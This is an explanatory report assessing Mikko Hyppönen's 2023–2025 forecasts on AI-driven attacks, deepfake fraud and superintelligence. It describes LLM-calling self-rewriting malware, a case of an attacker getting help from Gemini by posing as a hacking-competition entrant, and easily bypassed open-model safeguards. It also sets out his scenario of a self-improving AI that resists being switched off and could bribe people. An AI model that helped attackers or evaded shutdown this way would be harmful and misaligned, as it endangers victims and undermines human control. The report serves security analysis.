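# Mikko Hyppönen's talks and interviews on AI and security, 2023–2025

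## Who Mikko Hyppönen is, where he spoke, and what he said before 2023

Mikko Hyppönen, born in 1969, is a Finnish computer security researcher who spent 34 years at one Helsinki company fighting malware, or harmful software, such as viruses, worms and ransomware (which locks a victim's files until the victim pays). He started in 1991, when the company was called Data Fellows. It became F-Secure in 1999. In 2022 it split into a consumer business, which kept that name, and a corporate one, WithSecure. Hyppönen was chief research officer at WithSecure until he left in 2025 for a drone-defence company. Outside the security industry, people know him for Hyppönen's law, which is that any appliance sold as "smart" is vulnerable. The law began as a remark in a talk about internet-connected devices, according to Baillie Gifford's *Mikko Hyppönen* (2023), and it gave his book its title, *If It's Smart,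 It's Vulnerable*.

Hyppönen came to the field because he could read assembler, the language closest to what a processor executes. He told the hosts of Forcepoint's *The Spark of an AI Article in 1983, with Mikko Hypponen*, a podcast from another security firm, that he was working as a database programmer when the company received its first virus sample on a floppy disk and his boss passed it to him. He printed the code and worked it out with a pencil in a few days. A TED talk in 2011 then brought so many invitations that speaking became much of his job. He said he still does his own research, but for presentations and no longer to take apart new malware. So when he reports that "we" have found something, he is probably passing on the work of colleagues.

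### The talks and what survives of them

Hyppönen spoke about AI on more than a dozen public occasions between April 2023 and August 2025. A few of these are recorded at length in his own words. heise online's *These are the acute dangers of open source AI systems* is a full interview from SPHERE24, WithSecure's May 2024 conference in Helsinki. TNW's *Cybersecurity guru Mikko Hyppönen’s 5 most fearsome AI threats for 2024* (2024) quotes him from a video call. Transcripts are available for *The Spark of an AI Article in 1983 with Mikko Hypponen* (2023), an episode of Forcepoint's To The Point - Cybersecurity released on 7 November 2023, and for ITSPmagazine's *RSA Conference 2024 Keynote* (2024), a conversation held before his keynote in San Francisco.

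Even transcripts can contain errors. ITSPmagazine warns that software produced its transcript. In Forcepoint's transcript, he describes malware that uses a large language model (LLM) "to reroute its own code", where he surely said "rewrite". An LLM is an AI system that has learned to write prose and program code from very large amounts of text.

The written record of his big stage talks is mostly other people's summaries. A Dutch-language report in Computable covers "Artificial Evil", his keynote at SPHERE23, which the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (2023) lists for 24 and 25 May 2023. ITPro's *WithSecure Sphere 2024 live* (2024) covered the next year's keynote live and has only a few lines on generative AI, at the end, although he discussed a list of AI worries with heise at the same event. Tredger (2023), in *AI to render humans 'second most intelligent creations'*, reported from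 a summit in South Africa that ITWeb (2023) had announced for 6 to 8 June. A reporter for ITWeb's magazine, Brainstorm, spoke to him as he came off that stage, but the resulting article, *If it's smart, it's vulnerable* (2023), appeared only in December, so going by its date would place his remarks six months too late.

Black Hat's *Keynotes* (2025) gives the title and time of his Las Vegas talk. Two press reports, Gonzales's *Black Hat 2025* (2025) and Grunwald's *Black Hat* (2025), cover its content. Some video is available for checking the summaries. The speaker agency A-Speakers lists recordings of two keynotes, and London Speaker Bureau's *Mikko Hypponen* appears to list a third, from Black Hat.

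Organisers' pages provide some of the missing details about his talks. Nordic Business Forum's *Mikko Hyppönen* (2023) is a programme page with a date and an abstract, and the organiser later published a summary of the talk. it-sa 365's *Keynote! Mikko Hyppoenen* (2023), for the German trade fair it-sa, has an abstract and a video for registered users. HAIC (2025), a cybersecurity institute, announced a second presentation of "Artificial Evil", at Aalto University.

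Records of his other appearances are limited. The only record of what he said at RSA Conference 2023 is one sentence quoted by the journalist Maria Dinzeo. There is no record of a stage talk at RSA Conference 2025, only a podcast that Snyder (2025) recorded near the venue, *Mikko Hypponen of WithSecure*. Two more podcasts have short public descriptions: Between Worlds' *Mikko Hyppönen on the future of cybersecurity in an AI-driven world* (2024) and On Location With Sean Martin And Marco Ciappelli's *The Irreversible Impact of Technology* (2024). A Danish event listing, V2 Security's *Cybersecurity guru Mikko Hyppönen’s 5 most fearsome AI threats for 2024* (2024), gives only a title, a time and a theatre.

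| Date | Event and place | Title | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | RSA Conference, San Francisco | None on record | One sentence, in Dinzeo |
| 24–25 May 2023 | SPHERE23, Helsinki | "Artificial Evil" | Press report in Dutch, Computable |
| 6–8 June 2023 | ITWeb Security Summit, Sandton | None on record | Press report, Tredger; interview, ITWeb Brainstorm |
| 27 September 2023 | Nordic Business Forum, Helsinki | "Underestimated AI" | Abstract and summary, Nordic Business Forum; video |
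| 10 October 2023 | it-sa, Nuremberg | "Malware and machine learning: a match made in hell" | Abstract and restricted video, it-sa 365 |
| 7 November 2023 | To The Point podcast | "The Spark of an AI Article in 1983" | Transcript, Forcepoint |
| 1 January 2024 | Interview by video call | "5 most fearsome AI threats for 2024" | Article, TNW |
| 31 March 2024 | Between Worlds podcast | "The future of cybersecurity in an AI-driven world" | Audio, 37 minutes, Between Worlds |
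| 1 May 2024 | V2 Security, Denmark | Same as the TNW headline | Listing only, V2 Security |
| May 2024 | RSA Conference, San Francisco | "The First Decade of Corporate Ransomware" (not about AI) | Transcript of a preview, ITSPmagazine |
| May 2024 | SPHERE24, Helsinki | "We Can't Uninvent Things" | Live report, ITPro; interview, heise online; video |
| 2024 | Australian Cyber Conference, Melbourne | "The Irreversible Impact of Technology" (podcast) | Description, On Location With Sean Martin And Marco Ciappelli |
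| 31 March 2025 | Aalto University, Espoo | "Artificial Evil" | Abstract, HAIC |
| Spring 2025 | RSA Conference, San Francisco | Podcast interview | Description, Snyder |
| 6 August 2025 | Black Hat USA, Las Vegas | "Three Decades in Cybersecurity" (AI only near the end) | Press reports, Gonzales and Grunwald; apparently video |

This report leaves out Infosecurity Europe, the London trade show, because we found no AI keynote by Hyppönen there from 2023 to 2025. The one we found was scheduled for 6 June 2018, and Computer Weekly previewed it in *Offensive AI unlikely in the near future, says Mikko Hypponen*.

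### WithSecure's interest in the message

WithSecure sold protection against the danger that Hyppönen described. This is clearest in an interview he gave VentureBeat in 2022, on the day the company announced its new name. He predicted that criminals would soon automate their attacks with AI, said that WithSecure's technology would then "shine", and concluded that only "good AI" would protect anyone against "bad AI". That line recurs in the Nordic Business Forum abstract of 2023, the TNW interview and the Aalto abstract of 2025.

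The setting was often commercial too. At SPHERE24, WithSecure launched a generative AI feature for its security platform, ITPro reported. Heise disclosed that the company paid for its reporter's stay in Finland. WithSecure also ran a press programme there with a briefing by Hyppönen, and a separate session for Japanese media. The it-sa keynote appears under WithSecure's exhibitor listing. The V2 Security talk, given in WithSecure's name, took its title word for word from the headline of a TNW article about his fears, published four months earlier. Baillie Gifford, an investment manager, classes its own interview with him as advertising.

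Hyppönen also came to claim a longer head start for the company in machine learning (software that works out its rules from examples). In 2018 Computer Weekly credited him with eight years in security based on machine learning, and he admitted that the team had not recognised its early work as such. In November 2023 he told Forcepoint's listeners it had been 18 years. He was more careful in his April 2023 article for Help Net Security, *Malware and machine learning*, where he wrote that automation began in 2005 and later grew into machine learning.

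Summaries also distorted what he said. IAPP's *Ransomware gangs may have resources to hire AI experts*, a digest of his 2022 interview with the news site Protocol, says he claimed that defenders were no longer the only ones able to use AI. But Protocol had reported that ransomware gangs did not yet have the expertise.

Still, the sales motive does not explain everything Hyppönen said. A company that sells AI defence gains when customers believe that AI attacks have arrived, but for years he told them they had not. In 2018 he dismissed such claims as "marketing hype", and even in the VentureBeat interview on the day of the rebranding, he said the automation of attacks "hasn't happened yet". Because these statements went against his company's commercial interest, they deserve more trust than his forecasts that such attacks were about to happen.

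### Why criminals would not have AI, and what changed

In the 2018 interview with Computer Weekly, Hyppönen argued that criminal gangs would not get machine learning any time soon, for reasons that had more to do with the labour market than with technology. A gang would need somebody who could build machine-learning systems. Such people were scarce, and legitimate companies would pay them well; F-Secure itself, he said, would "import them from wherever they are". He argued that people go into cybercrime because they cannot make a legal living from their skills.

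Hyppönen took the need for an expert for granted, but he knew from F-Secure's own hiring that experts were scarce. He based his claim about motives on conversations with criminals he had met through his work with law enforcement, a sample that probably leaves out those who were never caught. He had more direct evidence for his conclusion, since he had not seen a single use of AI in all the gang malware that F-Secure had taken apart. The company's systems were by then processing up to 650,000 samples a day.

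He also hedged, saying that if AI platforms became widely available and easy to use, criminals would start using them, perhaps first for phishing emails (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money).

In Computer Weekly's 2019 article *AI-enabled cyber attacks a reality soon, warns Mikko Hypponen*, Hyppönen still held that people with AI skills had no need to turn to crime. But he said the tools were becoming so easy to use that criminals "will no longer have to find someone with a computer science degree". He said AI-enabled attacks could come "within the next year", crude at first but later good enough for malware to rewrite itself to get around obstacles. The closest criminals had come so far was feeding garbage data to defenders' machine learning systems, much as spammers had once filled their emails with random words to confuse spam filters.

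In an undated interview from his F-Secure period, Hyppönen explained why he still expected criminals to use machine learning (Gillhuber, *Expert expects AI arms race with hackers*, carried from the German news agency dpa). He said they were already checking by hand whether antivirus programs caught their ransomware, and altering it when they did. Machine learning could automate this and produce a new version every 15 seconds. Yet in May 2021 there was still no proof that self-rewriting malware existed, and well-paid legal jobs were still the bright side, according to *George Orwell was an optimist*, Kolkka's student account of his keynote at the AI for Good summit. That keynote, given before ChatGPT was released, already had the title "Malware and machine learning – a match made in hell", which he used again for the April 2023 article and the it-sa talk.

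In 2022 he changed a different part of the argument because ransomware gangs had become rich. VentureBeat cited the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis, which had identified more than $602 million in ransom payments for 2021, at least $180 million of it to one gang, Conti. Hyppönen said gangs with that much money could start to compete with legal businesses for the same experts, and that some people "will always go to the dark side" if the pay is tempting enough. He expected this to happen within 12 to 24 months.

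These two revisions do not fit together very well. In 2019 he gave up the premise that a gang needs an expert. In 2022 he brought it back, calling the search for skilled people the biggest barrier to large-scale AI, and instead gave up the premise that gangs cannot outbid honest employers. The 2019 version proved right. Once OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone could get help with code from a machine without first recruiting a specialist. Hyppönen told Baillie Gifford in March 2023 that he had not expected it to be so good at understanding programs and finding their security holes, and that this had come "much faster than I thought". By November he was telling Forcepoint that the barriers "have completely come down", and he gave no example of a gang hiring a machine-learning engineer. His point about salaries may well have been right all along, but it no longer mattered.

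It is harder to judge whether the forecast came true on time. In an article in April 2023, about a year after the forecast and before its deadline, Hyppönen declared that "the wait is over". But he had forecast that gangs would automate their attacks, and in November 2023 he was still waiting for that.

### The five threats of 2024

On 1 January 2024 TNW published Hyppönen's five main AI worries for the year:

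1. **Deepfakes:** AI-made images, voices or videos that pass for a real person.
2. **Deepscams:** his word for frauds that AI lets one criminal run on thousands of victims at once, with or without deepfakes.
3. **LLM-enabled malware:** malware that calls a language model while it runs, for example to rewrite its own code.
4. **Discovery of zero-days:** the use of AI to find software flaws that the maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed.
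5. **Automated malware campaigns:** attacks in which software, not a person, notices that a defence has blocked it, changes the attack and sends it out again.

He gave heise the same five in May, except that he worded the third as "creating malware with large language models", which would also cover a person who asks a chatbot to write a virus and then spreads it by hand.

Anyone can download and run an open model's trained weights, the numbers that make it work. Hyppönen usually calls such models "open source". People can use a closed model only through its maker's service, so the maker can cut off abusers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. TNW treated AGI separately from the five dangers on the list, as a bigger danger further off, and Hyppönen did not expect it in 2024. He ranked automated malware campaigns first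 among the five.

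## Automated attacks and malware that uses language models

Hyppönen ranked automated malware campaigns first because of an argument about speed that he repeated with little change from 2023 to 2025. He argued that security companies have automated their work since 2005, while attackers still work by hand but will sooner or later automate too. He concluded that only AI will then be able to counter AI-driven attacks.

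### Human speed against machine speed

F-Secure automated its malware analysis because it received so many samples. Hyppönen told Computer Weekly in 2018 that the company analysed 10,000 to 15,000 samples a day before it used machine learning and up to 650,000 afterwards. He called this a 50-fold gain in performance but gave no error rate for either period. He said that doing all this work by hand would take more skilled people than existed in the world. When the software could not classify a program as malicious or safe, it passed the program to a human analyst, who could then improve the algorithm.

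In November 2023, Hyppönen told Forcepoint that security companies had automated their whole response to attacks. They run decoy computers that attract attacks, and their software picks out unusual traffic, collects a sample, decides whether it is harmful, then builds, tests and sends out a detection for it. This happens while the attackers are asleep. When they wake up and notice that their web address has been blocked, they register a new one by hand. Hyppönen compared this to table tennis between a person and a robot. Once attackers automated too, he said, both players would be robots, and he admitted that he could only hope the defenders' robot would be faster.

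Hyppönen's premise that attackers work by hand is too broad. Tools that automate parts of hacking became widely available in the 2000s, and both attackers and defenders adopted them, according to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, Marcus Hutchins, writing as MalwareTech (2026), rejects the idea that AI brought machine speed to attacks. Hutchins stopped WannaCry, a ransomware worm that infected millions of systems in 2017 without anyone steering it.

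WannaCry spread automatically, but it did not detect that a defence had blocked it and return in a different form, which is what Hyppönen meant by an automated campaign. His premise holds if it is limited to this kind of adaptation, which attackers still did by hand even though they had automated spreading long before.

He also thought that attackers already had the technology they needed, but he did not say why they had not used it. They may have been earning enough without it. In the same Forcepoint interview, he described ransomware gangs with offices, middle managers and recruitment departments, all paid for by attacks carried out at human speed.

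### LLMorpher and the three worms

In April 2023, Hyppönen declared that malware using AI had arrived. His evidence was a single program, LLMorpher. A virus hobbyist known as SPTH wrote it and mailed it to him. Hyppönen's article in Help Net Security explains how the program works.

An ordinary virus copies its own code into other files, so antivirus software can recognise that code. LLMorpher infects Python programs and carries a description of its functions in plain English. Each time it copies itself, it sends the description to OpenAI's GPT, which writes new code to match. The copies therefore do the same thing with different code. Virus writers already varied their code in other ways, a technique called metamorphism, but Hyppönen believed nobody had used a language model for it before.

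SPTH seemed to want to break new ground and had no apparent interest in money or damage. But anyone could download the code, and Hyppönen worried that others would misuse it. He suggested that OpenAI could block the program's access to GPT, which it needs to work. He also suggested that security software could monitor what a program does, since its behaviour stays the same however the code changes.

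LLMorpher rewrites itself every time it copies itself, whether or not anything has blocked it, so it is not an automated campaign. The phrase "The wait is over" referred to one hobbyist's experiment.

By January 2024, Hyppönen told TNW, his team had found three worms of this kind. All three worked and were public on GitHub, but none had turned up in a real network. Two months earlier he had told Forcepoint's listeners that "our enemies" were already using such malware in real attacks. The later statement is more specific and fits better with what others have found. The Hacker News (2025) reported on MalTerminal, a Windows program that has GPT-4 write ransomware or code for controlling a computer remotely. It depends on an interface that OpenAI phased out in early November 2023, so somebody probably wrote it before then, but there is no evidence that anyone used it in an attack.

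### The forecast, date by date

Hyppönen made his shortest forecast for automated campaigns at SPHERE23, where CSO (2023) quoted him as saying that complete automation would happen "in the next couple of months". SC Magazine UK's *Mikko*, a later report on one of his SPHERE keynotes, is undated. It most likely describes his SPHERE24 keynote, because it ends with his point that nobody can take the benefits of a technology without its downsides, which was also the theme of that keynote according to heise online.

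| Date | Source | Hyppönen on automated campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Help Net Security | Technically possible, not yet seen |
| May 2023 | CSO | Will happen "in the next couple of months" |
| November 2023 | Forcepoint | Not yet seen, but "it could change tomorrow" |
| January 2024 | TNW | The number one security threat for 2024 |
| Probably May 2024 | SC Magazine UK | Attackers "have not automated their part" |
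| March 2025 | HAIC | Likely "in the near future" |

Hyppönen kept saying the change was close for almost two years, or longer counting his forecasts of 2019 and 2022. Each time, he acknowledged that it had not yet happened. But he did not explain in any of these places why the last deadline had passed, and "the near future" is too vague to be proved wrong. He did offer one usable test in April 2023, when he wrote that the change would be noticeable because attackers would start to react at machine speed.

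### Open and closed models

LLMorpher's dependence on GPT led Hyppönen to argue that the maker of a closed model can cut off abusers, but nobody can cut off an attacker who runs a downloaded model on a private server. In the TNW interview, he called the ability to cut off abusers "the benefit of closed-source generative AI systems". He had already predicted in April 2023 that malware would eventually carry a downloadable model, such as Meta's LLaMA, inside it.

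He was uncomfortable with this conclusion. "I love open source," he told heise in May 2024, but he saw no way to stop people from removing a model's safety restrictions once they had a copy of it. He suggested a hybrid, in which users could adapt part of the system themselves while the restrictions were in a separate application available only online. The published English text also calls this application "always open source", which is probably a mistake, since heise translated the interview into German and back.

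Hyppönen reasonably doubted that a hybrid model, with one part downloaded and the other online, would work. A criminal will leave out the online part unless the downloaded part cannot run without it, in which case the model is closed for practical purposes.

He was harsher about Meta, which he thought had opened its Llama models only because OpenAI had got ahead of it. Meta had first limited access to researchers, some of whom passed the model on at once, and then released later versions under what he called a "weird license". He said that criminals ignore licences anyway and that many of the models they used were based on Llama, but he gave no examples. WormGPT, the best-known criminal chatbot of the time, was reportedly built on the open model GPT-J instead, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. That weakens his remark about Llama but supports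 his concern about open models in general.

Hyppönen also told heise that he could not remember any rules that treated open and closed models differently, and that perhaps some were needed. The EU AI Act, which the Council of the EU adopted that same month, contains such a rule. Article 53 exempts providers of open general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls a systemic risk. This makes most open models easier to release, although Hyppönen worried that releasing them was already too easy. The Act was not yet in force, but he had followed its drafts and had praised parts of them to Forcepoint.

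### What attackers did with AI

In 2018, Hyppönen thought criminals lacked the skills to use AI, and for a while other researchers were similarly unimpressed by criminals' use of it. In 2023, the security company Sophos searched four criminal forums for discussions of language models. Its study, *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, found several chatbots on offer that supposedly matched WormGPT, but as the title suggests, criminals disagreed about the technology.

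CETaS (2024), a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, concluded in June 2024 that generative AI could not create working malware independently. It argued that models could not find or exploit software flaws without help, and that good malware takes strategic judgement to balance stealth, security and function. It expected much more disruption in the longer run. Its argument does not apply to programs like LLMorpher, because a person designed LLMorpher and the model only had to reword it.

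The first known case of LLM-enabled malware in a live operation dates from June 2025, 17 months after Hyppönen counted three worms. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes how APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used a program called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The program posed as an image generator while querying Qwen, an open model, for commands to collect system information and copy the victim's documents. It then ran the commands and sent the results to the attackers.

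PROMPTSTEAL did not rewrite itself, but Google found a closer relative of LLMorpher in PROMPTFLUX. One version was meant to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its entire source code every hour. PROMPTFLUX was unfinished, however. Its author had switched off a self-modification function, and it could not break into a network. Two and a half years after LLMorpher, self-rewriting malware was still experimental. Hyppönen had mostly talked about criminal gangs, but the group that first used a language model in a real attack was a state spying operation.

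These cases also complicate his division between open and closed models. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX, much as he had said a closed model's maker could. But PROMPTSTEAL reached its open model through a hosting service, Hugging Face, probably with stolen credentials, so a company could still block it. A third program, QUIETVAULT, searched for passwords and keys with AI tools that its victims had already installed on their computers. Closed models also did not always refuse attackers' requests. One attacker with links to China got help from Gemini by pretending to take part in a hacking competition.

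Attackers' use of AI then grew quickly. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, still mainly described productivity gains in scouting targets, deceiving people and developing malware. A few months later, *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) summarised the group's next report as describing a move from experiments to "industrial scale". According to TNW's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*, that report also covered autonomous malware that calls Gemini.

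Even so, Martin (2026) noted on 22 September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. But in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026), published on 24 November, three officials of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

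The attackers were using what the officials call agentic offensive frameworks, programs originally meant for organisations to test their own defences, in which AI agents carry out the steps of a break-in. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that, compared with people, these frameworks work faster, search more thoroughly, learn from failures at once and cost little to run. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) adds an example from Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike. An attacker told a model to find a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina and gave it no further guidance. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw. Loui said CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents.

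This is most of what Hyppönen had forecast. Software that learns from a failed attempt and tries again meets the core of his definition, and attackers now react at machine speed, which was his test. It arrived about three years after the deadline he gave at SPHERE23. He had described gangs that send out malware in bulk and replace whatever the security companies block, whereas the agents try every internet-facing system of a chosen target in quick succession.

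Hyppönen was also right to worry about open models. The NCSC officials named "cheap, capable open models" among the things that make these attacks possible, and Loui said that even older models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were good enough, with safeguards that are easy to get around. A year earlier, Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* had described Villager, a hacking tool that runs on DeepSeek and automates whole attacks. But the officials also named illegal resellers of model access. Criminals can use closed models through these resellers, so the maker's power to cut off abusers is less effective than Hyppönen assumed.

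### Whether only AI can stop AI

Hyppönen's conclusion does not follow from his premises. If attackers react at machine speed, a defender who relies on reacting must be just as fast. But a defender can also remove the weakness beforehand, and a patched flaw is closed to attackers of any speed. Hutchins makes this argument when he says that the defences that stop the fastest attacks do not require AI.

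Events in the autumn of 2026 support him. According to the NCSC officials, the agents exploited no new weaknesses, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the officials had seen. The agents were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the officials warned that future tools might be stealthier. Still, Kobie (2026) reported in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some companies were turning clients away by December because they could not keep up. These companies blamed AI for the rise in attacks, though others in the industry disagreed.

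Hyppönen's slogan also does not distinguish between recognising an attack and acting on it. His 2018 figures are good evidence that people alone could not have sorted the samples. Acting on the system's classifications is harder, as he acknowledged. He told CSO that customers call to ask why WithSecure has blocked a program they wrote. "We can't answer," he said, because the system had been training itself for so long that nobody could tell why it had blocked a program.

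Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, generalised from this kind of problem in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026). An attacker's software gets a clear signal when a break-in works, but defensive software often has no such signal. It also acts on live systems, where one bad firewall rule can cause the outage it was supposed to prevent, so someone has to weigh each step and take responsibility for it. According to Martin, Chismon concluded that organisations cannot yet rely on autonomous defence and should keep improving their security in the traditional way.

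A weaker version of Hyppönen's claim has better support. According to Assured (2025), the NCSC had warned that attackers would use AI to change their malware and infrastructure rapidly, and that only defenders with AI assistance would be able to cope. This is close to Hyppönen's argument, and the NCSC has no product to sell. Computer Weekly reported in 2026 that the British government is also building a national system in which AI agents would find weaknesses and defend against them, possibly without human intervention.

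Defenders probably do need AI, but they also need much else. In Hyppönen's claim that only good AI can stop bad AI, the word "only" was the weakest part and the most useful to WithSecure. In the April 2023 article, the claim comes directly after a recommendation to use security products with machine learning. By the Aalto lecture of March 2025, he had softened it slightly, saying it "may become evident" that good AI is the only effective countermeasure.

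## Deepfakes, mass fraud and superintelligence: how his tone changed from 2023 to 2024

Hyppönen's warnings about automated malware barely changed between 2023 and 2024, but he began to talk differently about AI as a whole. In May 2023 he told WithSecure's customers in Helsinki that humanity had to make rules for AI now. A year later he told them there that AI's benefits clearly outweighed its harms, and he told a reporter that runaway AI did not concern him much.

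### "Artificial Evil" and "Underestimated AI"

The SPHERE23 keynote opened with a deepfake of Hyppönen. As he walked on stage, his face appeared on a huge screen behind him and spoke in a woman's voice, with matching lip movements and expressions. Computable reported that a colleague had recorded the speech and ATmaCA Deepware had altered the picture. Hyppönen mentioned better cancer research and help against climate change as benefits of AI, but he spent most of the talk on the dangers.

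One example came from earlier that month, when a verified account named Bloomberg Feed, posing as the news agency, posted a picture of an explosion beside the Pentagon. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies' share prices, dropped and then recovered within ten minutes. Hyppönen thought the motive was money, since anyone who knows in advance when prices will fall can profit. That is plausible, but in Computable's account he offered no evidence that anyone had traded on the picture. The verified badge and the borrowed name, neither of which requires AI, probably fooled people as much as the image did.

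He said AI would have a greater impact than the Industrial Revolution. In his book he had predicted that people alive today would be remembered as the first generation to go online, and he now thought they would be remembered as the first to have AI. He expected AI to take over any work that people can do online, including that of lawyers and translators, but not the work of plumbers and cooks. By November he was much milder about jobs. He told Forcepoint that companies were too quick to replace staff with machines, and that workers were more likely to lose their jobs to colleagues who used AI better.

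He argued that the change would be too large for society to leave to the big technology companies. But he was generous to OpenAI, describing its release of GPT-4 as a cry for attention meant to show that regulation was necessary. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI without getting a board seat, from which he concluded that OpenAI considered the technology too risky for a commercial race. However, OpenAI was selling the product to the public, which seems inconsistent with keeping it out of such a race. TNW later pointed out that OpenAI had a simpler reason for secrecy, since copycats would reduce its income.

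In Computable's account of the keynote, Hyppönen named no particular rule. In November he gave Forcepoint an example he liked from the drafts of the EU AI Act: a duty to tell people they are dealing with a machine when this is not obvious.

In September 2023 he gave the talk "Underestimated AI" to business leaders. According to Nordic Business Forum, he told them that companies that adopted AI too late would end up like those that had ignored the internet. He said prohibition was no solution, although he found the origin of the training material "a little bit muddy". He recommended the chatbot Claude for summarising research papers and called its summaries of his own papers "perfect". He also warned, among other things, that recommendation algorithms were turning people into "slaves and doom scrollers", but his practical advice was to start using AI.

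Two weeks later he gave his talk in Nuremberg about malware and machine learning as "a match made in hell", and heise online afterwards described him as having been very pessimistic there. So some of the difference in tone that reporters noticed between 2023 and 2024 was already present between two audiences in the same autumn.

### Deepfakes and deepscams

A deepscam is dangerous because of the number of victims, not the quality of any fake. Hyppönen explained this with romance fraud, in which a swindler spends weeks winning a lonely person's affection and then asks for money. A human swindler can keep up only a few such conversations, and only in languages he speaks. Hyppönen told TNW that with a language model, the same person could work on 10,000 victims at once instead of three or four.

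Speakers of small languages may lose the most. Finnish has about five million speakers and is hard to learn, which must have put off many foreign scammers. Hyppönen told Forcepoint that Claude and GPT probably spoke better Finnish than he did.

Generated pictures also make it harder to detect adverts for holiday flats that do not exist. Criminals usually steal the photographs from real listings, so a suspicious customer can find the originals with an image search, but generated pictures have no originals.

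Hyppönen recommended that colleagues and relatives agree on a secret safe word to protect themselves against deepfakes. If someone on a call asks for money or a confidential document, the other person asks for the word first. He admitted that this sounded "a little bit ridiculous" but called it very cheap insurance. It works against even a perfect fake because the caller has to know the word, however convincing they look or sound. It doesn't help against a deepscam, where the victim and the swindler have never met and so have no agreed word.

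Employees must also dare to ask colleagues about a request. Hyppönen told Forcepoint about a fraud that needed no deepfake. A caller posed as a company's chairman and told a finance clerk that the clerk was now on the insider list and could discuss the matter only with him and the general counsel. The clerk could no longer ask a colleague for help, and probably felt important as well. Hyppönen saw no technical solution to this kind of fraud, but he considered it manageable, because even a large company has only a handful of employees who can move its money, and it can train them.

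He proposed a different remedy for deepfakes of politicians. Media companies would publish the original recordings of their interviews with a cryptographic signature, which proves that nobody has altered them. One sceptic who compared a suspicious clip with the original could then warn everyone else. This would help with a doctored interview, but not with a case like the Pentagon picture, which had no original and did its damage within ten minutes.

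#### How many he had seen

In January 2024, TNW reported that Hyppönen had seen only three financial scams with convincing deepfakes. In May, according to The Stack, he said he had seen evidence of only two attacks in which criminals imitated company executives. The May figure covers a narrower kind of fraud, so it does not show a decline. He expected both kinds to increase.

In the attacks on companies, the criminals prepared the fakes beforehand instead of generating them live. A recording cannot answer an unexpected question, so asking almost any question would have worked as well as a safe word.

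A small number of cases can still be expensive. ITPro reported that at SPHERE24 the Israeli security analyst Keren Elazari described how criminals in Hong Kong had used deepfakes of a company's employees on a video call to trick a finance worker out of more than $25 million. Hyppönen also brought up the case. According to Computable's *Event* (2024), he said that such fraud was technically possible but was not happening yet, presumably meaning that it was not yet common. It is unclear whether the Hong Kong case was one of the two attacks he mentioned.

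Official figures came two years later. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). That is about 4% of all losses reported to it. The figures cover every use of AI in fraud, not only deepfakes.

| Fraud in which victims recognised AI | Reported losses, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million |
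| Business email compromise (posing as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment) | More than $30 million |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $19 million |
| Faked job interviews | About $13 million |
| Calls from a supposed relative in distress | More than $5 million |

These numbers support Hyppönen's calm about fake executives, since the FBI's annual total for AI-assisted business email compromise is only slightly more than the loss in the single Hong Kong case. They also suggest that he was right to treat scale as a danger of its own. Investment fraud makes up about 70% of the AI losses, and SecureWorld describes criminals who use chat tools to hold thousands of personal conversations at once, which is what he meant by a deepscam. But the same criminals also use faked videos of celebrities, so the figures cannot separate the harm done by deepfakes from the harm done by scale.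 Automation has also not fully replaced people, and many of the largest frauds still depend on trafficked workers in Southeast Asia.

All these figures are minimums, because victims can report only the AI they noticed, and better fakes are harder to notice.

### Software that improves itself

Hyppönen worried about superintelligence before ChatGPT existed. In passages that Tredger quotes from Hyppönen's book, published in August 2022, he wrote that an AI able to program could write a better version of itself, which would write a better one in turn, until nobody understood how it worked. He also wrote that people would be wrong to think they could just switch it off, because it could anticipate what they would do.

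In a talk covered by SC Magazine UK, Hyppönen described how an AI could improve itself. It compiles its code, runs the new version, tells that version "this is your source code", and instructs it to improve the code. After a billion repetitions, he said, people would not understand the result. He told Forcepoint that he expected human-level AI within his lifetime and superintelligence right after it, since nothing would make progress stop at the human level. He also said that no law requires intelligence to come "from meat".

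The argument has gaps. Most of a language model's ability is in its trained weights, not in code it could rewrite line by line, so a better version usually requires more training. Hyppönen told heise online that training was slow and expensive, and that a single processor used 700 watts around the clock. A billion rounds of training are not feasible, although a dangerous result might take far fewer. Each round also needs a reliable test of whether the new version is better, or errors will accumulate along with the improvements.

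A system isn't dangerous just because nobody understands it. Hyppönen had admitted to CSO that WithSecure's own malware detection was already a "black box". His scenario is frightening because the system would also be more capable than people and might have different goals.

He told TNW that he therefore wanted AI to understand humanity and share its long-term interests, which researchers call alignment. This fits his frequent comparison that people cannot control their creations any more than they can control their children, since parents who cannot control a grown child may still have passed on some of their values. But he did not explain how engineers would give a machine such values or check that it had them.

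The most concrete safeguard he proposed was to deny AI the legal right to own property. He told Forcepoint that otherwise a superhuman intelligence with a billion dollars could bribe its way to whatever it wanted. Such a rule would hinder a moderately capable system, but a superintelligence like the one in his book would find people to hold the money for it.

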